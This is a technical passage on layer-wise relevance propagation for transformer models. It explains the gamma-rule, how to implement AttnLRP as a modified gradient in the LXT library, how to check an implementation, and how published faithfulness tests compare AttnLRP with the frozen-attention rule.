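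Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision had almost no effect on their results. They used double precision for most models and bfloat16 for Llama-3.2-3B, and measured how well the relevances picked out the subject of a sentence. This suggests that bfloat16 is adequate for heatmaps over tokens, but small numerical errors would hardly show in their measures, which depend mostly on which tokens rank highest and on how much positive relevance the subject gets. The finding also does not extend to 4-bit weights.

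### Noise in vision transformers

Heatmaps from vision transformers can look noisy even when every value is moderate in size. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this noise to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary erratically between similar inputs. They did not see it in language models and suspect that this may be partly because text is discrete.

Their remedy is the gamma-rule, a variant of the epsilon-rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's value. Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$. For a neuron with a positive value $z_j$, the rule is

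$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j ,$$

and for a negative value it uses the negative parts instead. Setting γ to zero gives the epsilon-rule without its stabiliser, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule for neurons with positive values.

When a neuron has one unit of relevance and its two inputs contribute 6 and −5.9, the contributions nearly cancel, and the epsilon-rule gives the inputs 60 and −59 units of relevance. The gamma-rule with γ = 0.25 gives them about 4.7 and −3.7. Under this rule, no input can receive more than $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$ times the neuron's relevance, which is 5 times for this γ. But the gamma-rule understates evidence against the neuron's value.

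Achtibat and colleagues searched over settings for γ and chose 0.25 for the convolution that turns image patches into tokens and 0.05 for linear layers outside attention. They kept the epsilon-rule for linear layers inside attention. They found that the same values worked best on two larger vision transformers, but caution that other models may need different ones. With the frozen-attention rule, the change more than doubled the faithfulness score on the vision transformer ViT-B-16.

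The softmax also contributes to the noise, which is another reason to freeze the attention weights, a shortcut Achtibat and colleagues recommend for vision transformers. The gamma-rule then applies only to the linear layers. When the softmax is skipped in this way, no relevance enters it, whereas the identity rule sends relevance through it unchanged.

*HiLRP* shows that γ can affect the total relevance as well as the noise. On two families of vision model, Swin and PVT-v2, every setting of γ conserved relevance. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, the total grew sharply when γ was zero and recovered only at the largest value tried. In every model, the location of the most relevant pixels depended on γ.

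*HiLRP* also writes the gamma-rule in a form that always boosts positive weights, whatever the sign of the neuron's value, which can turn a nonzero denominator into zero. For example, if two positive inputs contribute 4 and −5, a γ of 0.25 turns the 4 into 5, and only ε prevents a division by zero. The version that boosts weights according to the sign of the neuron's value avoids this.

### Recognising the symptoms

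A useful first check is to repeat the backward pass in double precision and record the total relevance and the largest value at each layer. If the problem persists, the layer where either one first jumps is a good place to look for the cause. Inspecting the heatmap alone is not enough, because some failures still produce a plausible one.

The collapse at a normalisation layer that still uses its ordinary gradient is the easiest failure to miss, because it raises no error. *HiLRP* describes how this can happen with timm, a library of vision models that defines its own normalisation layers. A program may replace the computation in the standard layer but not in timm's versions. *HiLRP*'s code therefore stops if any such layer runs without its rule.

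| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Relevances many orders of magnitude larger than the output logit, in any number format | A softmax rule gives relevance to scores near zero |
| NaN | The stabiliser is missing at a zero denominator, or float16 has overflowed |
| Total doubles at each product of two variable factors | The program applies the epsilon-rule to both factors without halving |
| Total near zero, but a plausible heatmap | A normalisation layer uses its ordinary gradient |
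| A score gets positive relevance from a weight that it lowers | The softmax rule leaves out the bias term |
| Speckled heatmap of an image, with values of moderate size | Gradient noise, which the gamma-rule reduces |
| Total moderately below the output logit | Normal for AttnLRP, because the softmax and learned biases absorb relevance |

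## Running the rules on a large language model

Computing AttnLRP as a modified gradient is the simplest way to run it on a real model, and it avoids most of the unstable divisions. One chooses an output to explain, runs the model forward as usual, and uses automatic differentiation to carry the modified gradient back to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input. Multiplying each component of a token's embedding by its modified gradient and summing the products gives the token's relevance.

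### Choosing what to explain

Relevance propagation usually starts from the output logit of the next token. However, part of that logit may be common to all tokens, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities that the output softmax produces. To explain why the model preferred one token to another, it is better to start from the difference between their logits.

Arras and colleagues explained the difference between two logits to see how models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Suppose "are" has a logit of 12 and "is" has a logit of 9. The rules then distribute 3 units of relevance, and a token that contributes 2 to both logits receives none. One backward pass from the difference is enough, because its gradient equals the gradient of the first logit minus that of the second.

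Contrasting logits also helps when a model's logits are negative. In GPT-2, the most likely token might have a logit of −40 while the others are around −45. Relevances that add up to −40 would make the prompt look like evidence against the most likely token. The *Quickstart* tutorial for LXT, the library that Achtibat and colleagues released, therefore starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and −1/N at each of the others, where N is the vocabulary size. In the example, the relevances then explain the gap of about 5 between the chosen logit and the average.

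The tutorial calls this equivalent to explaining the softmax output, but the two are roughly equivalent only if all tokens are about equally likely. The gradient of a token's log-probability weights each other token by its own probability, so a likely alternative counts far more than an unlikely one. With the tutorial's starting values, all the other tokens count the same.

An answer may also span several tokens. Mixtral 8x7b tended to reply in full sentences, so Achtibat and colleagues located the answer in each reply, computed a heatmap for each of its tokens and added the heatmaps together. A single backward pass started from all those positions gives the same sum. Either way, part of the relevance may go to earlier answer tokens, which the model generated. Flan-T5 usually gave the answer directly, so they explained only the answer's first token.

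The starting value depends on the implementation. Explicit LRP code starts with the logit itself, while the gradient version starts with 1 and multiplies the resulting gradients by the activations at the end. Starting the gradient version with a logit of 12 would multiply every relevance by 12, and starting it with a negative logit would reverse every sign.

### The modified backward pass

Arras and colleagues prove that a few changes to the ordinary backward pass are enough to reproduce AttnLRP's rules, with ε at zero:

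| Operation | Change to the gradient | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | None | Epsilon-rule |
| Product of two variable factors | Halve it | Half-split rule |
| Softmax | None | Softmax Taylor rule |
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as a constant | Passes through the division unchanged |
| Activation function | Replace the slope by output divided by input | Passes unchanged |

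The last change matters most where an activation function curves. SiLU, which is common in language models, turns an input of −2 into about −0.238. Its slope there is −0.091, so the ordinary gradient would turn one unit of relevance into −0.76. The ratio of output to input is 0.119, and using this ratio in place of the slope passes on exactly one unit.

For attention, the changes amount to two constant factors. Let $G$ be the gradient that arrives at a head's output. The ordinary backward pass computes, in matrix form,

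$$\nabla V = A^\top G, \qquad \nabla A = G V^\top, \qquad \nabla Q = \frac{\nabla Z\, K}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \nabla K = \frac{(\nabla Z)^\top Q}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where the softmax turns $\nabla A$ into $\nabla Z$. Each step is linear in the gradient it receives. Halving $G$ for the product of weights and values therefore halves everything that follows. Halving $\nabla Z$ for the product of queries and keys halves the gradients of the queries and keys once more. For the same incoming gradient, the results are

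$$\nabla V \to \tfrac12 \nabla V, \qquad \nabla Q \to \tfrac14 \nabla Q, \qquad \nabla K \to \tfrac14 \nabla K .$$

These factors account for the differences between AttnLRP and gradient times input in the worked example.

Because the factors are constants, a program can apply them outside the attention computation and so use fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which compute the softmax and both products in one operation without storing the full matrix of attention weights. Explicit LRP code cannot use a standard fused kernel because it replaces the softmax and the products with its own versions. Achtibat and colleagues left custom kernels to future work. The LXT documentation now describes a simple method that halves the gradient at the queries, the keys and the attention output, and leaves the kernel unchanged.

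For a model with Llama's structure, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
constant(t):  return t, but let no gradient through
halve(t):     return t/2 + constant(t/2)

normalise(x):     gain * x / constant(root_mean_square(x))
activate(z):      z * constant(silu(z) / z)          # 0 where z = 0
feed_forward(x):  W3 @ halve(activate(W1 @ x) * (W2 @ x))

attend(x):
    q, k, v = rotate(Wq @ x), rotate(Wk @ x), Wv @ x
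    out = fused_attention(halve(q), halve(k), v, causal=True)
    return Wo @ halve(out)

E = embed(tokens)                      # track gradients from here
f = model(E).logits[last, chosen]
G = gradient of f with respect to E
relevance[t] = sum over d of E[t, d] * G[t, d]
```

The gradient is taken with respect to the embeddings because token numbers are integers, which have no gradient. Multiplying activations by gradients in the same way gives relevances at any layer. For queries and keys, the gradient should be read at the input of `halve`, because the gradient at its output, which feeds the kernel, is still twice as large. A fused kernel does not return the attention weights or scores, so computing their relevances requires an ordinary attention implementation.

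Passing `constant(q)` and `constant(k)` to the kernel in this code and removing the halving at its output gives the frozen-attention rule. Keeping the halving with the same constants gives the third rule, which discards the query-key half of the relevance. That rule could separate the effect of the query-key path from that of the lower weight on long routes.

### Masks, shared keys, gates and experts

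A causal mask needs no rule of its own, because a masked token has an attention weight of zero and receives no gradient through that weight. Code that applies the softmax Taylor rule explicitly needs more care, because it would multiply the masked token's score of minus infinity by zero, which gives NaN.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. A shared key receives relevance from every query head that uses it. Automatic differentiation sums these amounts, so the code stays the same.

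Gated feed-forward layers also multiply two variable factors. Llama's layers compute $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x) \odot W_2 x$, where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The half-split rule gives each branch half of the relevance. The gate's half passes unchanged through SiLU, then back through $W_1$, and the other half goes back through $W_2$.

In Mixtral, a router computes the routing weights with a softmax over the scores of the experts it selects. The half-split rule gives half of the relevance to the experts' outputs and half to these weights. The softmax Taylor rule then propagates the weights' half back to the router's scores. Experts that the router did not select receive no relevance. If such a router selected only one expert, that expert's weight would always be 1, and the softmax would absorb all the relevance given to the weight.

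### Position encodings

Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens, so models add information about position. GPT-2 and BERT add a learned position vector to each token embedding. Llama, Qwen and Gemma instead use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens.

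For a given position, the rotation is a fixed linear map, so the ordinary gradient handles it correctly. Relevance can move between components of the query, but its total does not change. If a rotation by 90 degrees turns the query (1, 0) into (0, 1), relevance on the second component of the rotated query goes back to the first component of the original.

*Revisiting LRP* argues that this leaves out part of the explanation, because position should also receive relevance. It treats the input as pairs of tokens and positions, with a separate position for each layer. For position vectors added at the input, the epsilon-rule splits the relevance between the token vector and the position vector. If a component of the sum is 3, with 2 from the token and 1 from the position, the position receives a third of that component's relevance.

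For rotary encodings, the method treats the rotation matrix as a variable factor in a product with the query or key. The matrix therefore receives half of the relevance of each rotated query and key, and the original query and key can pass on only the other half if the total is to stay the same. The method then adds up the positive relevances of the token and of its position across all layers. A token whose components have relevances of 5 and −4 counts as 5, whereas under AttnLRP it would count as 1. The final scores therefore do not conserve relevance, even if the rules for the separate steps do.

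The half-split rule is a doubtful way to measure how position affects attention. It implicitly compares the rotation with a matrix of zeros, which would erase the whole query, whereas leaving the query unrotated would remove only the information about position. At position zero the encoding does not rotate the query, yet the rule still assigns half of the relevance to the rotation matrix.

*Revisiting LRP* reports better test scores than AttnLRP on several Llama models. But its method also drops negative relevances, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

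### Time and memory

Relevance propagation takes one forward and one backward pass per explanation, however long the prompt is. Deleting tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each token, or 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token prompt. But deletion uses less memory, because it does not have to keep every layer's activations for a backward pass.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory that LRP needs. The program stores activations only at selected layers and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. In a model with 36 layers, it could store the activations at every sixth layer and recompute six layers at a time, so it would hold about 12 layers' worth at once instead of 36. In general, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, at the cost of a second forward pass. (The text of Achtibat and colleagues calls the growth logarithmic, but their table and the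 documentation of LXT both give the square root.)

Switching off gradients for the model's parameters and storing the weights in fewer bits also save memory. With 4-bit weights and checkpointing, Mixtral 8x7b needs about 30 GB of GPU memory, according to LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*. Hugging Face's library, which supplies the model code, allows checkpointing only in training mode. That mode normally switches on dropout, which sets random activations to zero, so LXT's patches set the dropout rate to zero.

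Arras and colleagues measured how much faster the gradient version runs than the explicit one. On two types of GPU, the median speedup over 1,000 sentences was 1.83 to 1.98 times for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times for Llama-3.2-1B. The texts were short, averaging 30 tokens for BERT and 11 for Llama over the whole dataset. The speedup could be quite different on long prompts, where attention takes a larger share of the time and fused kernels help more.

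### Software

LXT contains both versions, but its developers now maintain only the gradient version. A single call replaces the relevant functions in Hugging Face's model code before the model loads. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for version 2.1, lists these models:

| Model family | Support in LXT |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, vision transformers | Supported |
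| GPT-2 | Supported, best with a contrast between logits |
| Qwen 3 | Experimental, with relevance skewed toward the first token |

The older explicit version also has code for T5 and Mixtral 8x7b. The newest language models in the table date from 2025, so users may have to patch later models themselves. For a model with the standard Hugging Face structure, this means changing the attention function, the normalisation layers and the feed-forward layers.

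The warning about Qwen 3 affects how to read its heatmaps, because LXT's example code divides all relevances by the largest absolute value before plotting. If the first token has a relevance of 20 and every other token is below 1, the others appear below 0.05 on the colour scale. Leaving out the first token makes the rest visible but does not show whether the skew comes from the model or from the rules.

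LXT's documentation describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use, so companies should check the terms before they build on it.

Arras and colleagues released a smaller toolbox, LRPx, with the code for their experiments on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. It computes both AttnLRP and the frozen-attention rule as modified gradients, which makes it convenient for comparing the two.

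*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a system meant to avoid separate code for each model. It reads the graph of basic operations that PyTorch records for automatic differentiation and applies an explicit rule to each operation. Rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. An operation counts as covered if a rule exists for it, so these figures don't show whether the resulting explanations are good.

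To divide relevance at an addition such as 6 + (−2), an explicit rule needs both numbers, but PyTorch's graph does not store them because the slope of an addition is always one. The gradient version does not have this problem. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues back through the graph until it finds stored values, and reconstructs the missing numbers from them. Unlike the epsilon-rule, the rule that Lee and Millan Arias give as an example shares relevance by absolute size, so it would divide 4 units into 3 and 1 instead of 6 and −2.

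On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP ran at 9.74 iterations per second and used 1.6 GB of memory, compared with 6.02 iterations per second and 0.96 GB for AttnLRP. For this test, Lee and Millan Arias used the gamma-rule and sent no relevance through the softmax. The result is therefore weak evidence about the speed of the full AttnLRP rules on a language model.

### Checking an implementation

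The modified model should produce the same output logits as the original, apart from rounding. Comparing their logits can catch mistakes. For example, LXT's documentation illustrates the change to RMSNorm, the normalisation layer in Llama, with code that subtracts the mean, which RMSNorm does not do. Copying that code into a Llama model would change its predictions.

Matching outputs do not prove that the changes took effect, because an unmodified model passes the same test. Patches are particularly at risk of not taking effect, because a new release of the model code can rename or move the function they replace. LXT's developers tested version 2.1 with version 4.52.4 of Hugging Face's transformers library. An attention layer can be tested by backpropagating the same gradient through its original and modified versions. The modified version's gradients should be half the original size at the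 values and a quarter of the original size at the queries and keys.

Another check is whether the token relevances add up to the output logit once the absorbed relevance is included. For a query whose attention weights have relevances $R_{A_k}$, the softmax absorbs

$$\sum_k R_{A_k} \Big( 1 - Z_k + \sum_i A_i Z_i \Big),$$

where the sums run over the unmasked tokens. In the worked example, this gives 1.5 × 0.725 + 0.25 × 1.824, or 1.544, as before. Adding the amounts for all queries, heads and layers to the token relevances should recover the output logit in a model without learned biases, such as Llama.

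Other models need further terms for the relevance absorbed by learned biases, by position vectors added at the input, and by the softmax in a router. A bias or position vector absorbs its own value times its gradient. The calculation needs the attention weights and scores, so it is best to run it on a short prompt without a fused kernel. Double precision helps because large positive and negative relevances may cancel.

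Calculating the absorbed amount from the softmax formula can expose a missing factor of one half or a normalisation layer that still uses its ordinary gradient. If the program instead calculates it as the relevance at a head's output minus the relevance at its queries, keys and values, the total balances by definition, even when the attention code is wrong. Even a correct total from the softmax formula does not identify which attention rule the program applied, because the frozen-attention rule balances too, so the test of the factors 1/2 and 1/4 is still necessary.

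## Testing whether the relevances are faithful

A correct implementation of a propagation rule can still produce explanations that have little to do with what the model relies on. Relevances are faithful to the degree that they match what the output depends on. Researchers can't measure this directly in a large model, so they use indirect tests. They remove tokens in order of relevance, check whether the relevance falls on a known answer, or compare each token's relevance with the effect of deleting that token. Propagating relevance through the attention weights does better on some of these tests, and freezing the weights does better on others.

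None of these tests measures conservation. Halving every relevance would leave all their results unchanged.

### Removing tokens in order of relevance

Achtibat and colleagues remove tokens one after another, starting with the most relevant, and record the explained logit after each step. With a good ranking, the logit falls quickly. They then start again from the least relevant token, and this time the logit should stay high for as long as possible. The score is the difference between the average logits of the two runs:

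$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f\big(x_k^{\text{least relevant first}}\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f\big(x_k^{\text{most relevant first}}\big) .$$

Suppose a model gives a three-token text a logit of 6. Removing the tokens one at a time, most relevant first, gives logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, which average 2.25. The opposite order gives 6, 5, 4 and 0, which average 3.75. The score is the difference between these averages, 1.5. A random ranking scores about zero, and a reversed ranking would score −1.5. Because the score is in logits, scores from different models are not directly comparable.

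To remove a token from a language model's input, Achtibat and colleagues set its whole embedding to zero. Such embeddings never occurred in training, so the logit may drop because the input is unusual and not because the word is missing. Using both orders reduces this problem, since both runs include zeroed embeddings, but the zeroing may not affect both equally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this objection in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of a set of interventions and that the model have been trained on inputs altered in that way. Zeroing embeddings in an ordinary language model fails the second condition, regardless of the score.

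The test also uses only how the tokens rank by relevance. Two rules that produce the same ranking get the same score, even if one gives the top token 90% of the relevance and the other gives it 20%.

### Checking against a known answer

For some tasks, people know which words the answer should depend on. SQuAD v2 is a set of questions about short passages, with the answer marked in the passage. Achtibat and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly and counted how often the most relevant token was in the marked answer. They also measured how much the tokens with positive relevance overlapped with the marked answer.

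This test assumes that the model uses only the marked words, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. In one of their examples, Mixtral was asked in what country Normandy is located and correctly answered France. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to "France" in the passage, while the frozen-attention rule gave the most to "Normandy". The test counts the second result as an error, although a model could hardly answer the question without attending to "Normandy".

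The answer marked in the dataset may also differ from the one the model gave. Lee and Millan Arias scored their explanations of RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, against both answers. The most relevant token was in the model's answer in 97.5% of cases and in the dataset's answer in 93.7%.

Arras and colleagues used grammar to decide which word should be most relevant. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so an explanation of why the model preferred "are" to "is" should give that word the most relevance. Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. Each sentence scores 1 if the subject is the most relevant word, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the scores are averaged.

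A parser labelled the subjects automatically, and such labels can be wrong. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to another. One method's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 in that benchmark, but Arras and colleagues found 0.81. They also tried a measure that rewards positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else. Gradient times input scored highest, at 0.50 to 0.61, and every other method scored below the 0.50 expected by chance. This is a bad measure because other words in a sentence can evidently support the right verb form too.

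### Comparing with leave-one-out

You et al. delete one token at a time, record how much the logit changes, and correlate these changes with the relevances. Of the tests, this one most directly measures what would happen without a given word.

Leave-one-out scores can miss words that are redundant with each other. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the classifier to label the review positive. Deleting only one of them barely changes the output, so both get scores near zero, even though the classification depends on the pair.

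Leave-one-out can therefore do badly on the removal test. You and colleagues ranked tokens by their leave-one-out scores and ran that test on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). On SST, leave-one-out scored 0.78, slightly below AttnLRP's 0.83 and the frozen-attention rule's 0.79. On IMDB it scored 3.14, less than half of either rule's score. The set-up may explain part of that gap, because they deleted single tokens to get the leave-one-out scores but removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16. Still, a method that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out would have scored only 3.14 on IMDB, so the two tests can't be measuring the same kind of faithfulness.

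You et al. also scale each explanation to sum to one before computing the correlation, which reverses the correlation's sign if the original total is negative and has no effect if it is positive. AttnLRP's total can differ widely from the logit, as in the worked head, so this scaling could in principle lower AttnLRP's average correlation. You et al. do not report how often totals were negative.

### How much of AttnLRP's lead comes from attention

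The largest published gaps in favour of AttnLRP come from Achtibat and colleagues. They ran the removal test on LLaMa 2-7b with 4,000 samples from each of two tasks. One was classifying IMDB reviews, using a final layer they trained on top of the model, and the other was predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, with a context of 512 tokens. AttnLRP scored 2.50 on IMDB and 10.93 on Wikipedia, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for the frozen-attention rule. The standard errors are about 0.05 and 0.13, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gaps. On Mixtral 8x7b, the most relevant token lay in the marked answer in 96% of cases for AttnLRP and 50% for the frozen-attention rule.

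These figures overstate the case for propagating through attention, because the methods also differed elsewhere. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated feed-forward layers or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the frozen rule to them by treating the gates and the routing weights as constants too. Their ablation starts from this fully frozen version and switches on AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

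| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Attention, gated layers and router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

The attention rules account for about half of the gain on LLaMa 2-7b and 43% of it on Mixtral. Flan-T5-XL, which the paper describes as having neither gates nor a router, shows only a small gain. The attention rules still help on every model in the table, which is evidence for propagating relevance through attention. But someone who replaces only the attention rule in a frozen implementation should expect the results in the table's second row, not those in the last.

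These shares depend on the order of the steps, and Achtibat and colleagues always added the attention rules first. They did not test frozen attention together with the half-split rule in the gated layers, the combination that Mehri and colleagues derive in *LibraGrad*. If the gains add up, this combination would score about 2.1 on IMDB and 9.3 on Wikipedia, close to the results for the attention rules alone.

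Freezing the gates and the router seems particularly harmful in Mixtral. The fully frozen rule scored 50%, below the 56% for plain gradient times input, which usually does much worse, and the 91% for a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines them across layers. The frozen rule's low score on Mixtral is therefore a poor predictor of its score on a simpler model.

Even the second row does not show that the queries and keys carry the useful information, because halving on the value path could also have improved the ranking. The ablation has no version that halves the value path and discards the rest.

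### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues provide the widest comparison across model families, with about 29,000 sentences from real text. They scored only the sentences in which the model chose the correct verb form. These are the mean reciprocal ranks:

| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | Random relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.149 |
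| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP wins on BERT and Llama and loses on GPT-2. Each of the six models has the same winner under two further measures, which are how often the subject is among the two most relevant tokens and how much of the positive relevance falls on it, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to the choice of measure. Arras and colleagues could not explain it, since the models have mostly similar components.

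ALTI-Logit scored highest on both GPT-2 models, with 0.808 and 0.852. It follows the contributions of tokens forward through the layers and also treats the attention weights as constants. So two quite different methods that hold the attention weights constant beat AttnLRP on GPT-2. On the Llama models, ALTI-Logit scored only 0.623 and 0.557.

The large gap on Llama again mixes two effects, because AttnLRP's half-split rule also applies to the products in Llama's gated feed-forward layers. BERT and GPT-2 have no such gates, so the comparison isolates attention in those models. Propagating gains 0.068 on BERT-base and loses 0.072 on GPT-2 small. On this evidence, the attention rules alone have no consistent advantage.

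Special tokens may also play a part. Llama's tokeniser normally puts a start-of-text token before every sentence, and BERT's adds markers at both ends, while GPT-2's adds nothing. Attention heads often put a lot of weight on such tokens, and the frozen rule assigns relevance to whatever a head averages. In the Everest example of Achtibat and colleagues, the frozen rule gave the start token a lot of relevance and AttnLRP did not. ALTI-Logit also gave it a lot of relevance in the Llama heatmaps by Arras and colleagues.

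The scores fit this idea. On Llama-3.2-1B, the frozen rule ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of sentences. Given its mean reciprocal rank of 0.533, the subject came first in at most 38% of sentences and second in at least 31%. Under AttnLRP, the subject came first in at least two thirds of sentences. A single token that regularly outranks the subject would produce this pattern. If that token is the start-of-text token, leaving it out before ranking would remove much of AttnLRP's lead, which is easy to check. This would explain why AttnLRP does better elsewhere, but not why it does worse on GPT-2.

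### Layer by layer in BERT

The strongest evidence for freezing comes from You and colleagues, who used BERT-base models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On SST, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the frozen rule. On IMDB, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. You and colleagues suggest that the longer IMDB reviews contain more words that overlap in meaning.

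Their introduction describes the frozen rule as weaker on removal tests, but in their results AttnLRP leads on SST (0.83 to 0.79) and the frozen rule leads on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36).

They also froze the attention weights in some layers and propagated through them in the others. BERT-base has 12 layers, and layer 12 is the closest to the output:

| Layers with frozen weights | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
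|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the correlation improves mainly when You et al. freeze the middle and later layers. Freezing layers 7 to 12 gives a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than freezing all layers. Layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers, and that propagating through the softmax may be better in the early ones.

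The IMDB results only partly support this. Freezing the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while freezing the first seven, eight or nine raises it to 0.30. On the removal test, freezing layers 9 to 12 already gives the full 6.75, and freezing the first eight layers brings no improvement. Freezing the last two layers therefore makes the explanation better by one test and worse by the other, for the same model and reviews, so a mixed scheme chosen on one test would not be a safe default for the other.

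The removal scores on SST are too erratic to rank the schemes by. Freezing layer 1 alone raises the score from 0.83 to 0.87, but freezing it in addition to layers 2 to 12 lowers the score from 0.98, the highest of all, to 0.79. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 means very little compared with swings of that size, and You et al. give no standard errors.

The architecture cannot explain the disagreement with Arras and colleagues, because both studies used BERT-base. AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb, while the frozen rule was better at predicting the effect of deleting a word from a short review. The studies differed in training, task and test.

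### Vision transformers

In image models the choice of attention rule matters much less. With the gamma-rule in the linear layers of both methods, Achtibat and colleagues obtained these removal scores on ImageNet photographs:

| Model | Frozen attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP leads by 1% to 3%, whereas on ViT-B-16 the gamma-rule alone raised the frozen rule's score from 2.53 to 6.06. Anyone who compares AttnLRP with the gamma-rule to a frozen implementation without it would attribute to the attention rules an improvement that comes almost entirely from the linear layers.

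Lee and Millan Arias found that their version, which skipped the softmax, scored the same as AttnLRP on ViT-B-16 (1.46). They replaced image patches with blurred copies instead of black pixels, so the close result does not depend on one way of removing pixels.

Using a different method, Mehri and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that unbalanced gradients rather than attention are the main problem in explaining vision transformers. They inferred this because their corrections to the gradient also improved explanations of MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, and because the correction for normalisation layers mattered most.

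Newer benchmarks mostly compare whole methods, which makes it hard to tell how much the attention rule contributes. *Playing the network backward* tested ViT-B/16 on 565 images with pixel masks around the objects. AttnLRP did best on the test that flipped the most relevant pixels and measured the remaining output. But a new method that freezes the attention weights placed more of its relevance on the object, scoring 0.711 against AttnLRP's 0.644.

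Freezing alone cannot explain that lead, because the new method scored only 0.509 with its default settings and the weights still frozen. The gain came from other settings, such as a temperature that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes. When the method's developers replaced freezing with the ordinary gradient through attention, the score dropped from 0.711 to 0.624, which favours freezing. However, the ordinary gradient differs from AttnLRP's rule because it lacks the halving.

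*DAVE* (2026), another method in that benchmark, also holds the attention weights fixed. It then averages explanations over slightly shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern that the patches leave in heatmaps. It scored no higher than 0.644 for placing relevance on the object. Whether a frozen-attention method outperforms AttnLRP therefore depends on what else the method does.

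*Revisiting LRP* used AttnLRP as its baseline on three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. Adding relevance for position improved 9 of 12 removal scores. The comparison doesn't include a frozen-attention version, so it can't help in choosing between the rules, but it shows that a better score can come from parts of the model other than the softmax.

### More recent language models

Few direct comparisons exist for language models newer than Llama 3.2. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why small Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models give wrong answers on standard benchmarks. They explained the difference in logit between the wrong token and one that would have corrected the answer. They chose AttnLRP for its faithfulness in earlier tests and found its relevances informative for some failures but not others.

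*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice between the rules adjustable. Its method carries the direction of the explained token backwards through the model and gives the query, key and value paths in each head separate weights that add up to one. It uses AttnLRP's linearisation of the softmax. In attention, weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 reproduce AttnLRP, and weights of 0, 0 and 1 reproduce the frozen rule. Other weights match neither rule, and the theory gives no reason to consider AttnLRP's weights the best.

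On Llama-3.1-8B, Jantsch and colleagues zeroed either the most relevant tokens or all the others and measured the probability of the correct next token. Their method had the highest combined score on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Known 1000 (facts) | 28.1 | 19.6 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 30.2 | 11.9 |

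The other methods did not include AttnLRP or the frozen-attention rule, so the scores support the general approach but do not show which of the two is better. The runner-up on SQuAD averaged the last token's attention to each word, without a backward pass. When the model copies the answer from the passage, even crude methods find it, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a method will work on harder ones.

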